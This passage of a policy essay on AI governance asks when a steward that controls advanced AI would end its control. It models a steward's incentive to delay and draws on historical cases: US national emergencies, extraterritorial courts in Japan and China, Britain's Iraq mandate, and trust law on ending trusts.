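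Still, this was a commercial contract, which the two companies could rewrite whenever both preferred a different deal. They did so at least three times between the start of 2025 and April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Both also had a lot to trade: the October deal alone set Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about 27 per cent and committed OpenAI to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The beneficiaries of a steward's control, by contrast, take no part in the negotiations and have little to offer in exchange for an earlier ending.

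A fixed end date also works better for financial obligations than for safety controls. A company can stop sharing its revenue after 2030 whether or not anyone has built AGI, but a misaligned superintelligence won't become safe because a deadline has passed.

It is also uncertain whether the companies dropped the clause because it was vague. OpenAI wanted to restructure, raise capital and sell through other cloud providers, and Amazon was planning to invest $50 billion in it. The companies might have dropped a clear trigger for the same reasons. OpenAI never formally declared AGI while the clause was in force, so nobody found out whether a panel of experts could have settled whether AGI had been achieved.

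## Why a steward may never find the condition met

OpenAI stood to gain by declaring that it had achieved AGI, but most stewards would stand to lose by declaring success. A coalition with a monopoly on advanced AI, for example, would lose that monopoly soon afterward.

The argument that such a steward will stay too long has three premises:

1. The steward gains from staying in control.
2. The steward decides whether the condition is met, and the evidence is ambiguous enough to support either answer.
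3. Delay costs the steward little.

If all three are true, the steward can keep finding the condition unmet for years after it is met. It might gain money, safety from rivals or good jobs for several thousand people. Foreign powers were in this position for decades in China, where they kept their own courts under treaties that let them judge when Chinese law had improved enough.

The third premise probably matters most. A steward would examine the evidence carefully if every extra year of control were a heavy burden on it, however much it liked being in charge.

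### A threshold for one review

Suppose the steward reviews the condition once a year, and let q be the probability that it is met. By the earlier formula, an impartial judge ends control when q is greater than L / (L + D), where L is the loss from ending control too early (previously P) and D is the loss from one more year of needless control.

If the steward also gets a private gain, b, from each extra year, whether or not the condition is met, its expected loss from waiting falls from q × D to q × D − b. It ends control only when that loss exceeds (1 − q) × L, the expected loss from ending, or equivalently when q exceeds (L + b) / (L + D).

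| Who decides | L | D | b | Ends control when q is greater than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial judge | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Steward with a modest gain | 90 | 10 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Steward with a larger gain | 90 | 10 | 10 | 1.00, so never |
| Impartial judge who fears a mistake more | 190 | 10 | 0 | 0.95 |

The steward that never leaves counts every loss to the beneficiaries in full, so it isn't especially selfish. It stays because its gain from a year of control, b, is at least as large as everyone else's loss from a needless year, D. Whenever this is true, no evidence will be enough to make it leave, whatever the value of L.

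Even the modest gain halves the doubt the steward will tolerate, from 10 per cent to 5. If research removes a tenth of the remaining doubt each year, this steward will keep control about seven years longer than the impartial judge would.

A very large L makes even the impartial judge wait almost forever. If L is 1,000,000 and D is still 10, she has to be 99.999 per cent sure, and it's hard to imagine evidence about AI that would make anyone that sure.

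The threshold falls if D includes the risk that control becomes permanent. Ord counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, like extinction, so suppose that permanent rule by the steward would also be a loss of 1,000,000. If each extra year brings a 1 per cent chance of it, D rises by 10,000 and the threshold falls to about 99 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance, the threshold is about 91 per cent. Anyone who wants to wait for near-certainty therefore has to be nearly certain that people could still remove the steward next year. The steward is badly placed to judge this because it might gain from permanent control, in which case b rises along with D.

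The model leaves out the better evidence that waiting can produce, which is a good reason to wait even for someone with nothing to gain. But it also leaves out that a judge who waits this year can still end control too early next year, so she may only have postponed the loss. The model takes q as given, whereas a real steward chooses which research to fund and which results to publish. And nobody knows L or D, so a steward can defend almost any threshold by picking suitable numbers.

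### Bad faith, bias and caution

Suppose a fair reading of the evidence makes it 93 per cent likely that the condition is met. If the loss from ending control too early (L) is 90 and the loss from continuing it after the condition is met (D) is 10, an impartial judge would end control. A steward acting in bad faith also believes the 93 per cent, but waits because it gains 5 from staying. A sincerely biased steward never thinks about its own gain, but concludes from the same evidence that the likelihood is only 88 per cent. A cautious steward accepts the 93 per cent and gains nothing from staying, but puts the loss from ending control too early at 190. All three stewards announce that the condition has not yet been met, and they may well publish the same reasons.

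Sincere bias could be the most common of these. People who think AI is extremely dangerous are more likely than others to work for a body that restrains it, and once there they will spend their days reading about failures. A passage in the Drucker Institute's *Joe's Journal* describes how institutions that exist to do good come to see their mission as "a moral absolute" and stop weighing it against its costs. As they get closer to their objectives, they grow more frustrated and work harder at what they already do. This is a management writer's observation rather than a measurement, but it applies well to a safety agency.

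Outsiders could ask the steward to state in advance what evidence would satisfy it, and they should become suspicious if it keeps adding requirements as researchers meet the old ones. But researchers do keep discovering new ways for AI systems to fail, so an honest steward would also keep adding requirements.

A long series of refusals is better evidence than one, but it builds up slowly. Suppose the beneficiaries at first think the steward is equally likely to be impartial or determined never to leave, and that an impartial steward would have a 10 per cent chance of finding the condition met at each yearly review. After ten refusals, they should be 74 per cent sure that the steward will never leave. After twenty, they should be 89 per cent sure, but the steward will have had twenty years to make itself hard to remove.

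The threat of exposure may deter a steward that is lying, but not one that believes what it says. A rule that control ends by default would remove the cautious steward along with the other two, even if its caution was right.

### National emergencies in the United States

American emergency powers fit all three premises. A president who declares a national emergency gets powers that Congress normally keeps for itself or delegates much more narrowly. The president also decides whether the emergency is over.

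Congress has tried to fix this before. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including one Franklin Roosevelt declared over the banks in 1933, as Becky Little recounts for the History Channel's website. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four. Under the Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress also gave itself the power to end one by a simple majority in each chamber, without the president's signature.

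According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), presidents have since declared 91 emergencies under the Act, and more than half are still in effect. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists them all with their status in June 2026. Forty-seven were clearly in force, ten of them dating from 2001 or earlier, and the status of several others was uncertain. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 50 early in the year and notes that senators in the 1970s were appalled to find four.

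The oldest US national emergency still in force dates from November 1979, when Iranian students were holding American diplomats hostage in Tehran. The president renewed it for another year in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and the two countries were still carrying out their agreements from January 1981. Both reasons may be true, but no test defines normal relations, and whether relations become normal depends partly on the president's own foreign policy. A steward can be in the same position if its conduct helps keep the condition for ending its control unmet.

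*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) explains why a president loses little by delaying the end of an emergency. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overrule the executive without giving the president a chance to veto. Congress therefore now needs two-thirds of each chamber to end an emergency against a president's wishes. Courts often decline to decide whether an emergency exists because they consider that a political question, but they sometimes limit what a president can do with one. In February 2026, for example, the Supreme Court struck down Donald Trump's emergency tariffs. The Cato Institute adds that each party loses interest in limiting these powers when its own president holds them.

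Diamond's main example looks more like bad faith than bias. In January 2025 Trump declared an emergency, saying the country was producing too little energy, and a year later he renewed it without further explanation. Meanwhile his administration was trying to block new wind power. Someone who feared a shortage would be unlikely to do that. Diamond works for an environmental law organisation and opposes the policy, but his method is good because outsiders can check whether a steward's actions fit its finding, even though they can't see what it believes.

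The yearly expiry has had little effect, because the president can prevent it with a one-page notice. In 2018 the White House renewed a second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, two months late. The Brennan Center notes that the emergency had technically lapsed, but it is still in force.

Still, the length of an emergency is weak evidence that it should have ended sooner. Most of these declarations support sanctions, and the government may have good reasons to continue them after any sudden crisis has passed. Presidents have also ended more than 30 declarations by revoking them or letting them expire, although new declarations on the same subject replaced several of them. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023 through a joint resolution that President Biden signed.

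The emergency over South Africa ended in July 1991, after less than six years. Congress had passed separate sanctions in 1986, over Ronald Reagan's veto, and listed five steps that would end them, such as releasing Nelson Mandela and repealing particular apartheid laws. President George H. W. Bush found that South Africa had taken all five. The African National Congress disagreed, because it believed the government was still holding political prisoners. The specific list made it harder to keep changing the conditions, but the sanctions may also have been easier to end because the White House had never wanted them.

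### Bodies that outlive their purpose

A steward would also be an organisation, and people often say that government organisations never disappear. In the 1970s, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman tested this by checking how many American federal agencies from 1923 still existed in 1973. Of the 175 agencies in his 1923 group, 148 (85 per cent) did.

His method made agencies look more durable than they are, because he missed every agency the government created and abolished between his two dates and looked only at executive departments. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 251 no longer existed by the end of 1997. Lewis gives this as 62 per cent, but the correct figure is 59 per cent, as reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

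Public bodies do close, but Lewis attributes this mostly to their political opponents coming to power. An agency's yearly risk of termination was about 67 per cent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its creation. This offers little reassurance about an AI steward, because voters can change the party in power in Washington, but most of a steward's beneficiaries could not vote it out.

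Closing an agency doesn't necessarily end its powers, either. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out its remaining functions. Lewis observes that this is usual. If a treaty dissolved an AI project and passed its monopoly to a successor, the project would count as terminated in his data.

His most encouraging estimates imply that, other things equal, agencies meant to be temporary had about 3.7 times the yearly risk of termination of other agencies. One such agency was the Resolution Trust Corporation, which cleaned up after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Writing an ending into an agency's design seems to help, though governments may also give temporary agencies jobs that are easier to finish.

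Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of termination in its first fifty years peaks about five years after it starts. If AI stewards followed the same pattern, a steward in its tenth year would be less likely to be terminated than one in its fifth. AI stewards might well be harder to remove than any of these agencies because they could use superintelligence to resist losing their funding.

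The March of Dimes, an American charity, survived success in another way, by adopting a new mission. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938, as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio. It funded Jonas Salk's vaccine, which the government licensed on 12 April 1955, and polio fell from tens of thousands of new cases a year to a handful. The foundation celebrated the vaccine, and in July 1958 its president, Basil O'Connor, announced that it would now work to prevent birth defects. According to the March of Dimes, he had been preparing the move for five years, which means he began before the vaccine was licensed.

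Baghdady and Maddock (2008), in *Marching to a Different Mission*, describe how the foundation first broadened its aims and lost donations, volunteers and public support, then recovered once it concentrated on birth defects. It later took on premature birth as well.

Nobody needs to regret this, since the charity went on to do useful work and donors who disliked the new mission could stop giving. Beneficiaries of an AI monopoly couldn't withdraw their support as easily. A steward that had solved alignment could honestly certify its success and then offer to keep its powers for a new purpose, such as preventing misuse or managing unemployment. According to the self-interest argument, a steward will deny success, but it doesn't need to do so to keep its powers if it has a good second mission.

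### Britain leaves Iraq early

Sometimes a steward is in more of a hurry to end its control than the body checking its work. After the First World War, the League of Nations made Britain responsible for Iraq under a mandate, which was supposed to last until the country could "stand alone". In 1929, without requiring any further progress, Britain promised to support Iraq's admission to the League in 1932, which would end the mandate.

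In 1931 the League adopted general tests for ending a mandate, including a settled government that could keep order, adequate finances and courts that gave everyone equal justice. Its Permanent Mandates Commission, a group of experts who reviewed the governing powers' reports, had doubts about Iraq and worried in particular about its minorities. But the Commission had no inspectors in the country and relied heavily on British information. Francis Humphrys, the British high commissioner, assured its members that if Iraq proved unworthy of their confidence, Britain would bear the moral responsibility. Iraq promised to protect its minorities and joined the League in October 1932.

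In August 1933 Iraqi troops and irregulars massacred hundreds and possibly thousands of Assyrians, a Christian minority, in and around the village of Simele. Many Assyrian men had served in forces that Britain raised, which had made them unpopular with other Iraqis. The massacre was the kind of harm the Commission had feared, though it doesn't prove that a longer mandate would have protected the Assyrians.

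Britain had little to gain from staying. Governing Iraq cost money, and both British taxpayers and Iraqi nationalists wanted the mandate to end. A treaty signed in 1930 would let Britain keep air bases in Iraq and move troops through the country after independence, so Britain could give up the mandate and still keep much of what it valued.

In the model, b was negative. If the steward loses 5 a year by keeping control, its threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85. If it also bears only 20 of the 90 lost when control ends too early, because the rest falls on other people, its threshold falls to (20 − 5) / (20 + 10), or 0.50. It would then give up control as soon as it thought success was more likely than not.

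Stewards are therefore likely to leave too early when control is a heavy burden on them, when others would suffer most from a mistake, or when they can keep the main benefits without the formal responsibility. A halt on AI could easily burden the governments enforcing it, which would be holding back their own companies, giving up tax revenue and facing criticism at every election. They would be harmed too if a superintelligence escaped control, but politicians who expected to be out of office by then might not give that much weight.

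The benefits of a monopoly would usually far outweigh the burdens for its owner, so a monopolist is more likely to keep control too long than to end it too early. But it might also announce the end of control too early if the terms let it keep the data centres and the best models.

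## Conditions judged by the party that gains from delay: foreign courts in Japan and China

In the late nineteenth century, a British merchant accused of a crime in Yokohama or Shanghai was tried in a British court, often with the consul as judge. Western powers had obtained this privilege, called extraterritoriality, by treaty. They came to accept that they should give it up once local law was good enough, but they expected to decide when that was. Japan got rid of the foreign courts in 1899, but China did not until 1943.

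### What the privilege was worth

Jurisdiction depended on the defendant's nationality, so a Chinese trader who wanted to sue an American had to go to an American court. In *Legal Imperialism* (2010), the political scientist Turan Kayaoglu counts 44 Western courts in Japan's treaty ports in the mid-1880s. Around 1926, China had 26 British, 18 American and 18 French courts.

Some of the foreign courts' verdicts caused great anger. In 1886 the British freighter Normanton sank off Japan, and the officers and crew survived in the lifeboats while every Japanese passenger drowned. A British court at Hyogo cleared the crew of misconduct, though after an outcry another British court sent the captain to prison for three months. Two decades later, an American judge in Shanghai acquitted Henry Demenil, who had killed a Tibetan lama. The judge blamed the killing on Demenil's "nervous condition", and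 blamed that condition partly on the mountain air.

The privilege could also save foreigners money. An international commission that studied the system in 1926 recommended that foreigners pay Chinese taxes while it lasted, and that the powers stop protecting businesses whose real owners were Chinese. Each year of delay therefore benefited the people who held the privilege, and this benefit corresponds to the private gain in the threshold model.

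### The standard of civilization

Western lawyers justified the foreign courts by a "standard of civilization", which a country had to meet before they would treat it as fully sovereign. Gerrit Gong reconstructed the standard in *The Standard of 'Civilization' in International Society* (1984). A "civilized" state had to protect life, property and freedom of trade and religion, especially for foreigners. It needed a reasonably efficient bureaucracy and the ability to defend itself. It had to follow international law, maintain permanent diplomatic relations, and have courts and published laws that gave justice to foreigners and natives alike. It also had to broadly share the customs of "civilized" society, which ruled out polygamy and slavery.

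Anyone could check whether a country had published a criminal code, but no legislation could prove that its people's customs were civilized. A foreign government that wanted to keep its courts there could therefore always find some shortcoming.

Western jurists and diplomats developed the standard without consulting the countries they judged by it, and applied it unevenly. Kayaoglu points out that foreigners in Latin America complained of injustice and lawlessness much as they did in Asia. In Uruguay they even demanded consular courts, but Western states never imposed extraterritoriality there.

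### Japan

Britain signed its *Treaty of Peace, Friendship, and Commerce* with Japan in August 1858, one of five similar treaties Japan made that year. None of the treaties set a condition for ending the foreign courts. From July 1872, either side could ask for a revision, but the other didn't have to agree to any particular change.

By 1887 Japan's foreign minister, Inoue Kaoru, had negotiated a plan to replace the consular courts with Japanese ones. For fifteen years, foreign judges would have formed the majority in cases involving foreigners, and Japan would have submitted its new legal codes to foreign governments for approval. Critics inside and outside the government objected that this gave foreigners a say in the laws of the whole country, and Inoue resigned. Okuma Shigenobu, his successor from 1888, tried to limit the foreign judges to the highest court. In October 1889 Okuma lost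 a leg when a nationalist threw a bomb at him, and the government dropped the plan.

Inoue's plan would have had the foreign powers formally certify Japanese law. Japan got much better terms by waiting five more years. Under the 1894 treaty with Britain, reproduced in The World and Japan Database's *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Commerce and Navigation*, British jurisdiction would end on the day the treaty took effect, without any further decision by Britain. That day would come a year after Japan gave notice, and at least five years after the signing.

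Japan accepted a condition in a note separate from the treaty. In Kimberley and Aoki's *Exchange of Notes*, Aoki, the Japanese envoy, promised Kimberley, the British foreign secretary, that Japan would not give notice to bring the treaty into force until the parts of its codes still in abeyance were in effect. This condition was easy to verify, but it didn't guarantee good laws. Japan was still rewriting its civil code, and Britain reserved no right to approve the result. The new code took effect on 16 July 1898, exactly four years after the signing, just as Japan became free to give notice. UK Parliament's *Treaty of Commerce and Navigation between Great Britain and Japan* dates the treaty's entry into force to 17 July 1899, almost the earliest day possible.

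In return, British subjects gained the right to live, travel and trade throughout Japan, and kept their perpetual leases in the old foreign settlements. The treaty also held Japan's duties on many British goods to between 5 and 15 per cent. Japan did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911.

### China's promise without a date

In 1902 Britain promised China that it was "prepared to relinquish" its rights when "satisfied" with Chinese law, the arrangements for administering it and "other considerations". The United States and Japan made the same promise in 1903. Foreign courts in Japan had ended only four years earlier, and Japan was now one of the powers judging China's legal system.

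The promise had no date and no standard of proof, and only the powers themselves could certify that its conditions had been met. Because it also depended on "other considerations", even excellent courts might not be enough.

At the Washington Conference in 1921, China asked the powers to give up their extraterritorial rights at the end of a definite period, as Willoughby (1927) recounts in *Foreign Rights and Interests in China*. Its delegate, Wang Chung-hui, described five modern legal codes, some already in force, and a new system of courts with trained judges. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, replied that the powers had already conceded the principle, and that the open question was how well China administered justice. The conference agreed to send a commission to investigate this. Each power would appoint one member and remain free to reject any recommendation.

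The powers also agreed not to demand concessions from China in return for accepting the recommendations. But this rule didn't cover the commission's first meeting, which was due by May 1922 and didn't happen until January 1926. China asked for the first delay, partly to finish translating its codes, and said it would be ready by November 1923. Willoughby blames the later delays mainly on the other powers, especially France. According to China's minister in Washington, the French wouldn't proceed until China settled the "gold franc" question, a dispute about the currency of its debt payments.

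Twelve of the thirteen commissioners represented governments with extraterritorial rights, and Wang represented China. They reported unanimously in September 1926, although Wang added that he didn't approve every statement in the findings. The commission found considerable progress on codes, courts and prisons. But the courts were inefficient, and many subjects had no clear law. Many supposed laws were only executive orders, which the president or the justice ministry could change at any time. Military officials often disregarded civil rights.

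An impartial judge might well have reached the same conclusion in 1926, when rival generals were fighting over China. The commissioners also criticised the foreign powers' own abuses, so self-interest doesn't explain everything they wrote.

Their recommendations were far more specific than the 1902 promise. China should protect its judges from interference by officials and soldiers, and complete eight named laws, including a civil code and a patent law. It should also adopt a uniform procedure for making laws, build more modern courts and prisons, and fund them adequately. Once China had "reasonably complied" with all the recommendations, the powers "would be warranted" in giving up their rights. They might consider doing so in stages after China had carried out the main items.

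The recommendations didn't provide for a second inspection, however, or specify who would decide what was reasonable. Each power was still its own certifier.

### Arguing about compliance

In April 1929 China's new Nationalist government asked the United States to give up its extraterritorial rights as soon as possible. Directory and Chronicle's *Extraterritoriality* (1937) reprints the note, which promised that the civil and commercial codes would be ready before 1 January 1930. China also argued that some foreigners had already lost the privilege and had no cause for complaint. Germans, Austrians and Russians had been living under Chinese law for several years, and their treatment was probably the best evidence of how China would treat other foreigners.

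In August the United States replied that China had not "substantially carried out" the commission's recommendations and still lacked independent courts (Directory and Chronicle, *Extraterritoriality*, 1936). It offered only to discuss a gradual handover, for example by area.

*The Minister in China (MacMurray) to the Secretary of State* (1929), a telegram from the American minister, records China's reply. China argued that the 1926 report was out of date, and that the United States had given up similar rights in Turkey, whose courts had been no better. It added that the privilege endangered foreigners because it made people resent them. If that was right, the powers were helping to create the danger they gave as their reason for keeping the privilege.

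Other countries had been more willing to give up their rights. The China Project's *A long war won* lists Denmark, Spain, Italy, Belgium and Portugal as having agreed to do so by 1929. But their agreement depended partly on what other powers did, so each government that held out made it easier for others to keep their rights.

At the end of 1929 China declared that all foreigners would be under its laws from 1 January 1930, but the United States and Britain kept their courts open. British and Chinese negotiators had largely agreed on a treaty by June 1931, with a longer transition for Shanghai. Then Japan, one of the powers that had told China to protect its judges from soldiers, invaded Manchuria, and the talks stopped.

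By 1941 the United States was waiting for peace rather than court reform. In a note that May, the U.S. Department of State promised to move rapidly towards giving up the remaining rights "when conditions of peace again prevail". In 1942, *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs (Hamilton)* considered acting sooner. The first argument it listed against doing so was that the government had recently promised to act after the war.

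Britain and the United States gave up their rights in China while the war was still going on. *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in China (Gauss)* (U.S. Department of State, 1942) shows that by September 1942 both wanted brief treaties. Britain suggested some special status for Shanghai, but the Americans preferred to end every special right. Both countries signed treaties with China on 11 January 1943, without sending another commission first.

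| | Japan's 1894 treaty with Britain | Britain's 1902 promise to China |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | British jurisdiction ends when the treaty takes effect | Britain is prepared to give up its rights when satisfied |
| Certifier | Japan, which promises to have its codes in force before giving notice | Britain |
| Date | At least five years after signing, and one year after notice | None |
| Default | Foreign courts continue until Japan gives notice | Foreign courts continue until Britain acts |
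| Bargaining power | A stable government with growing armed forces, and access to the interior to offer | Little during the civil wars, more as a wartime ally |
| Time from signing to the end | 5 years | 40 years |

The default was the same in Japan and China, but it did no harm in Japan because the government that had to act was the one that wanted the foreign courts to close.

### Why Japan was earlier

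Kayaoglu attributes the end of the foreign courts to legal reform. Japan, Turkey and China built state legal institutions that Western lawyers recognised, with written codes and modern courts, and Western states then gave up their own courts there. Reviewing his book in *Schattenboxen*, Berchtold (2011) discusses the precondition for abolishing the foreign courts and accepting these states as equals in international law.

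Legal reform explains the end of foreign courts well in Japan, where the new codes came into force just before the courts closed. It explains China less well. By 1935 China had a civil code, a revised criminal code and laws on insurance and bankruptcy, which covered much of the commission's list, but the foreign courts stayed for another eight years. Kayaoglu's defenders could reply that Chinese judges still weren't independent, and that this mattered more than any code. They may be right, but that doesn't explain why the powers gave up their courts in 1943 without establishing that the judges had become independent.

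Foreign powers gave up their courts in Turkey in 1923, three years before it adopted a civil code modelled on Switzerland's. Turkey had just won a war, which suggests that military power mattered more than legal reform.

Lai (2014) similarly links Japan's full membership of international society to its victory over China in 1895. The dates don't fit this view well, because Britain signed its treaty nine days before the fighting began. Britain may already have noticed Japan's growing strength, and the victory may have helped Japan with other powers, such as Germany and France, which signed in 1896. But Kayaoglu has a good objection to explanations based on power alone. Belgium and Switzerland had extraterritorial rights in much larger countries, and could hardly have imposed those rights by themselves.

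The Allies' wartime interests best explain when they gave up their extraterritorial rights in China. They were fighting alongside China and presenting it as a great power, so keeping foreign courts there was an embarrassment. The rights had also lost most of their value because Japanese troops had occupied the main treaty ports. On 9 January 1943, two days before the Allied treaties, Japan made an agreement with the Chinese government it had set up in Nanjing, promising to end its own extraterritorial rights.

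Reform probably made it easier for Western governments to justify leaving, but power and interest had more influence on when they left. Britain gave up formal control in China, as in Iraq, when keeping it no longer brought much benefit.

### What an AI treaty could take from this

The comparison is a reason to distrust any clause under which control ends when the steward is satisfied. Such a clause lets a steward that wants to stay too long do so without breaking its promise. The commission's detailed list helped less than China might have hoped, because the powers still decided whether China had complied. A treaty on AI could instead let the beneficiaries' representatives give notice once certain public facts were true, as Japan could once its codes were in force.

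Letting the beneficiaries decide when to end a control would be riskier with AI. If Japan had given notice too early, some British residents might have had unfair trials, and Britain could have protested or negotiated new protections. Beneficiaries who ended a halt on AI too early might not get a second chance, so they would need a much better test than checking whether a legal code was in force.

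Two cases also cannot show that the wording caused the difference. Britain may have accepted clear terms with Japan because it was already willing to leave. If so, a reluctant steward would refuse to sign the same terms. Kayaoglu lists sixteen places where Britain had extraterritorial courts, and only five ended them by negotiation. In the other eleven, Britain or another foreign power took over the country.

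The standard of civilization was also an instrument of domination. The foreign courts existed to serve foreigners, whereas an AI steward is supposed to act for everyone, including the people it restricts. Calling the powers' departure from China late implies that their condition was fair, but many Chinese thought the courts should never have been there. A steward guarding against a real danger from AI could have a much better reason than the powers did for refusing to give up control, even if it justified its refusal in the same words.

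## A purpose achieved or impossible: how trusts end in law

The foreign powers in China decided for themselves whether Chinese law had improved enough, but a court can overrule a trustee. In a trust, a founder hands property to a trustee, who must manage it for somebody else's benefit. The trustee is the legal owner but can't spend the property on itself. A private trust usually has particular beneficiaries, such as the founder's children, who can sue a trustee that breaks the terms. A charitable trust has a purpose, such as relieving poverty, and a public official, usually the attorney general, can sue on the public's behalf.

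Like a trustee, a steward with special powers over AI would hold them for other people and for a purpose. Judges have been deciding for centuries when a trustee's job is over, and a treaty could borrow some of their rules.

### When no purpose remains

The Uniform Trust Code is a model law that most American states have adopted in some form. Under section 410, which the Kansas Judicial Council reprints with the drafters' comments, a trust ends if the founder revokes it or if it expires under its own terms. It also ends when "no purpose of the trust remains to be achieved", or when its purposes have become unlawful, contrary to public policy or impossible to achieve. The version in force in Massachusetts, the General Court's *Section 410*, is almost identical.

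A trust can end without anyone certifying that its purpose has been achieved. But the trustee still has the money, and if it insists that there is work left to do, somebody has to go to court. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Estates and Protected Individuals Code* (1998), a trustee or a beneficiary can ask a court to confirm that a trust has ended. For a charity, the attorney general can also bring a case.

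The trustee then has to wind up the trust. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 817* requires the trustee to "proceed expeditiously" to distribute the property, though the trustee may keep a reasonable reserve. The trustee can send the beneficiaries a proposal, and they lose the right to object after 30 days. That deadline applies only if the trustee has told them about it and given them enough facts to judge the proposal.

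### Two rules about beneficiaries

English and American courts have given opposite answers on whether beneficiaries can end a trust before it has done what the founder intended.

In Saunders v Vautier (1841), a man had left East India Company stock in trust for a child, who was to receive it with the accumulated income at 25. The child turned 21, then the age of majority, and asked for everything at once. The court gave it to him, because the stock was already his and the will had only postponed the payment. Wilde (2023), in *How far does the rule in Saunders v Vautier apply*, describes how judges later widened the rule. In 1860 a grandson was due to benefit from the publication of his grandfather's manuscripts, for which the will set aside £1,000. He doubted that the book would sell, and the court let him take the money instead. In another case that year, a founder had expressly forbidden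 his beneficiaries to take cash in place of annuities, but the judge let them take it.

To end a trust themselves, the beneficiaries must all be adults of sound mind, own the whole interest between them and agree unanimously. According to a textbook that Waters (2023) quotes, they can then do so "without reference to the wishes of the settlor [the founder] or the trustees".

Adelbert Claflin tried the same thing in Massachusetts. His father had left him a third of the proceeds of his remaining personal property, with $10,000 payable at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. Adelbert collected the first payment and sued for the remainder before he turned 25. Nobody else had any claim to the money, so he would probably have won in England. But in *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that a founder may attach lawful conditions to his own property.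 The judges saw some sense in these conditions, since Adelbert was less likely to spend the money while the trustees had it.

The English rule treats the gift as the beneficiary's property, while the American rule protects the founder's plan. Section 411 of the Uniform Trust Code is a compromise between the two for private trusts that the founder can't revoke alone.

| Who agrees to end the trust | What else the Uniform Trust Code requires |
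|---|---|
| The founder and all the beneficiaries | Nothing, even if an important purpose remains |
| All the beneficiaries, without the founder | A court must conclude that no material purpose needs the trust |
| Only some of the beneficiaries | A court must be satisfied that it could have ended the trust with everyone's consent, and that the others will have adequate protection |

A material purpose must have some significance, and the drafters warn judges in their comments not to infer one too readily. Judges should normally have evidence of a particular worry, such as that a beneficiary is bad with money. According to the comments, the third Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American law, would let beneficiaries end even a trust that still served a material purpose, if their reasons for ending it outweighed that purpose.

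Children and people not yet born can't consent, so both countries let others consent for them. English courts have been able to do this since the Variation of Trusts Act 1958. Under the American code, a representative's consent is invalid to the extent that the representative has a conflict of interest.

### A gift to end slavery

When Francis Jackson of Boston died in 1861, he left $10,000 to trustees, including the abolitionists William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips, to create "a public sentiment that will put an end to negro slavery". He left them another $2,000 to help fugitive slaves. Some of his heirs challenged the gifts, and while the judges were considering the case, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. The heirs could now argue that Jackson's aim had been achieved and the trust had nothing left to do.

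The court rejected this in January 1867. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others*, the testator's immediate purpose was the moral education of the people, and his ultimate purpose was to improve the condition of Black Americans. Abolition had not fully achieved either. The judges wrote that antislavery sentiment would remain useful "so long as selfishness, cruelty, the lust of dominion" and indifference to the weak survived.

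Nobody could ever finish a purpose described like that. The judges had better evidence in the will itself, where Jackson hoped that his trustees would become a permanent organisation. They also compared a third gift, for women's rights, whose trustees were to continue "until the rights of women shall be established equal with those of men". The antislavery gift had no such limit. (The women's rights gift failed for a different reason: its aim was to change the law, which the court did not consider charitable.)

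A court official then looked for a new use for the money. Four of the seven active trustees wanted some of it to support the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, a newspaper with at most 3,000 subscribers and buyers. The official thought this would do very little for the freed slaves, and recommended giving the whole antislavery fund to an organisation that ran schools for them. The court agreed. The $1,049.90 left in the fugitives' fund would go to poor people of African descent in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery.

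The quarrel continued. The trustee Samuel May wrote a defence of his conduct for the *Standard*. According to the archive record of the piece, *Francis Jackson's antislavery bequest*, the editor declined to print it and passed it to Phillips, who also refused. By 1869 four trustees, including Phillips, wanted to give the schools no more than $5,000 and spend the rest on winning Black men the vote. They believed that Jackson would have preferred this, and they may have been right. In *Attorney General v. Garrison*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled that the decree was binding and that campaigning for the vote was political, not charitable, and it removed all four trustees.

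### Why success can redirect a charity

The court in Jackson's case applied cy-près, a doctrine whose name means "as near as possible". Roughly, it applies when a founder makes a lawful gift for a charitable purpose without limiting it to one institution or method, and circumstances later make the original plan illegal or impracticable. A court then chooses a new use for the money, as close as it can to what the founder wanted, instead of returning it to the heirs.

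The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court relied on old examples. Queen Elizabeth I had founded a hospital for forty lepers. When leprosy had almost disappeared and only three members remained, a court transferred the money to a general infirmary that gave lepers preference. In 1670 Lady Mico left £1,000 to buy the freedom of poor slaves. By the time Britain abolished slavery in its colonies, the fund had grown about a hundredfold, and it was used to educate the newly freed people.

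Under the modern American code, courts presume that founders would rather their money went to another charity than back to their families. England's Charities Act 2011 explicitly lets a court redirect a gift whose original purposes "have been as far as may be fulfilled". Wilde quotes a judge who put it more strongly: "A charity once established does not die, though its nature may be changed."

Cy-près is a sensible way to treat money, which is as useful to a school as to a newspaper, but it would be dangerous to apply it to a monopoly on advanced AI. People accept the monopoly because of a particular danger, and when that danger is gone, nobody should look for the next most suitable reason to keep it. The March of Dimes found its own second mission after polio, whereas a steward under cy-près could have a court find one for it. A treaty could let the steward's money and buildings go to related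 work but provide that its special powers end.

### Waiting to pay off the national debt

In 1928 an anonymous donor, later identified as Gaspard Farrer, gave about £500,000 to start a National Fund. According to the England and Wales High Court (2020), the fund was to grow until the trustees fixed a date on which it was large enough, alone or with other money, to pay off Britain's national debt. The terms therefore set a condition for achieving the fund's purpose and left the trustees to certify that it had been met.

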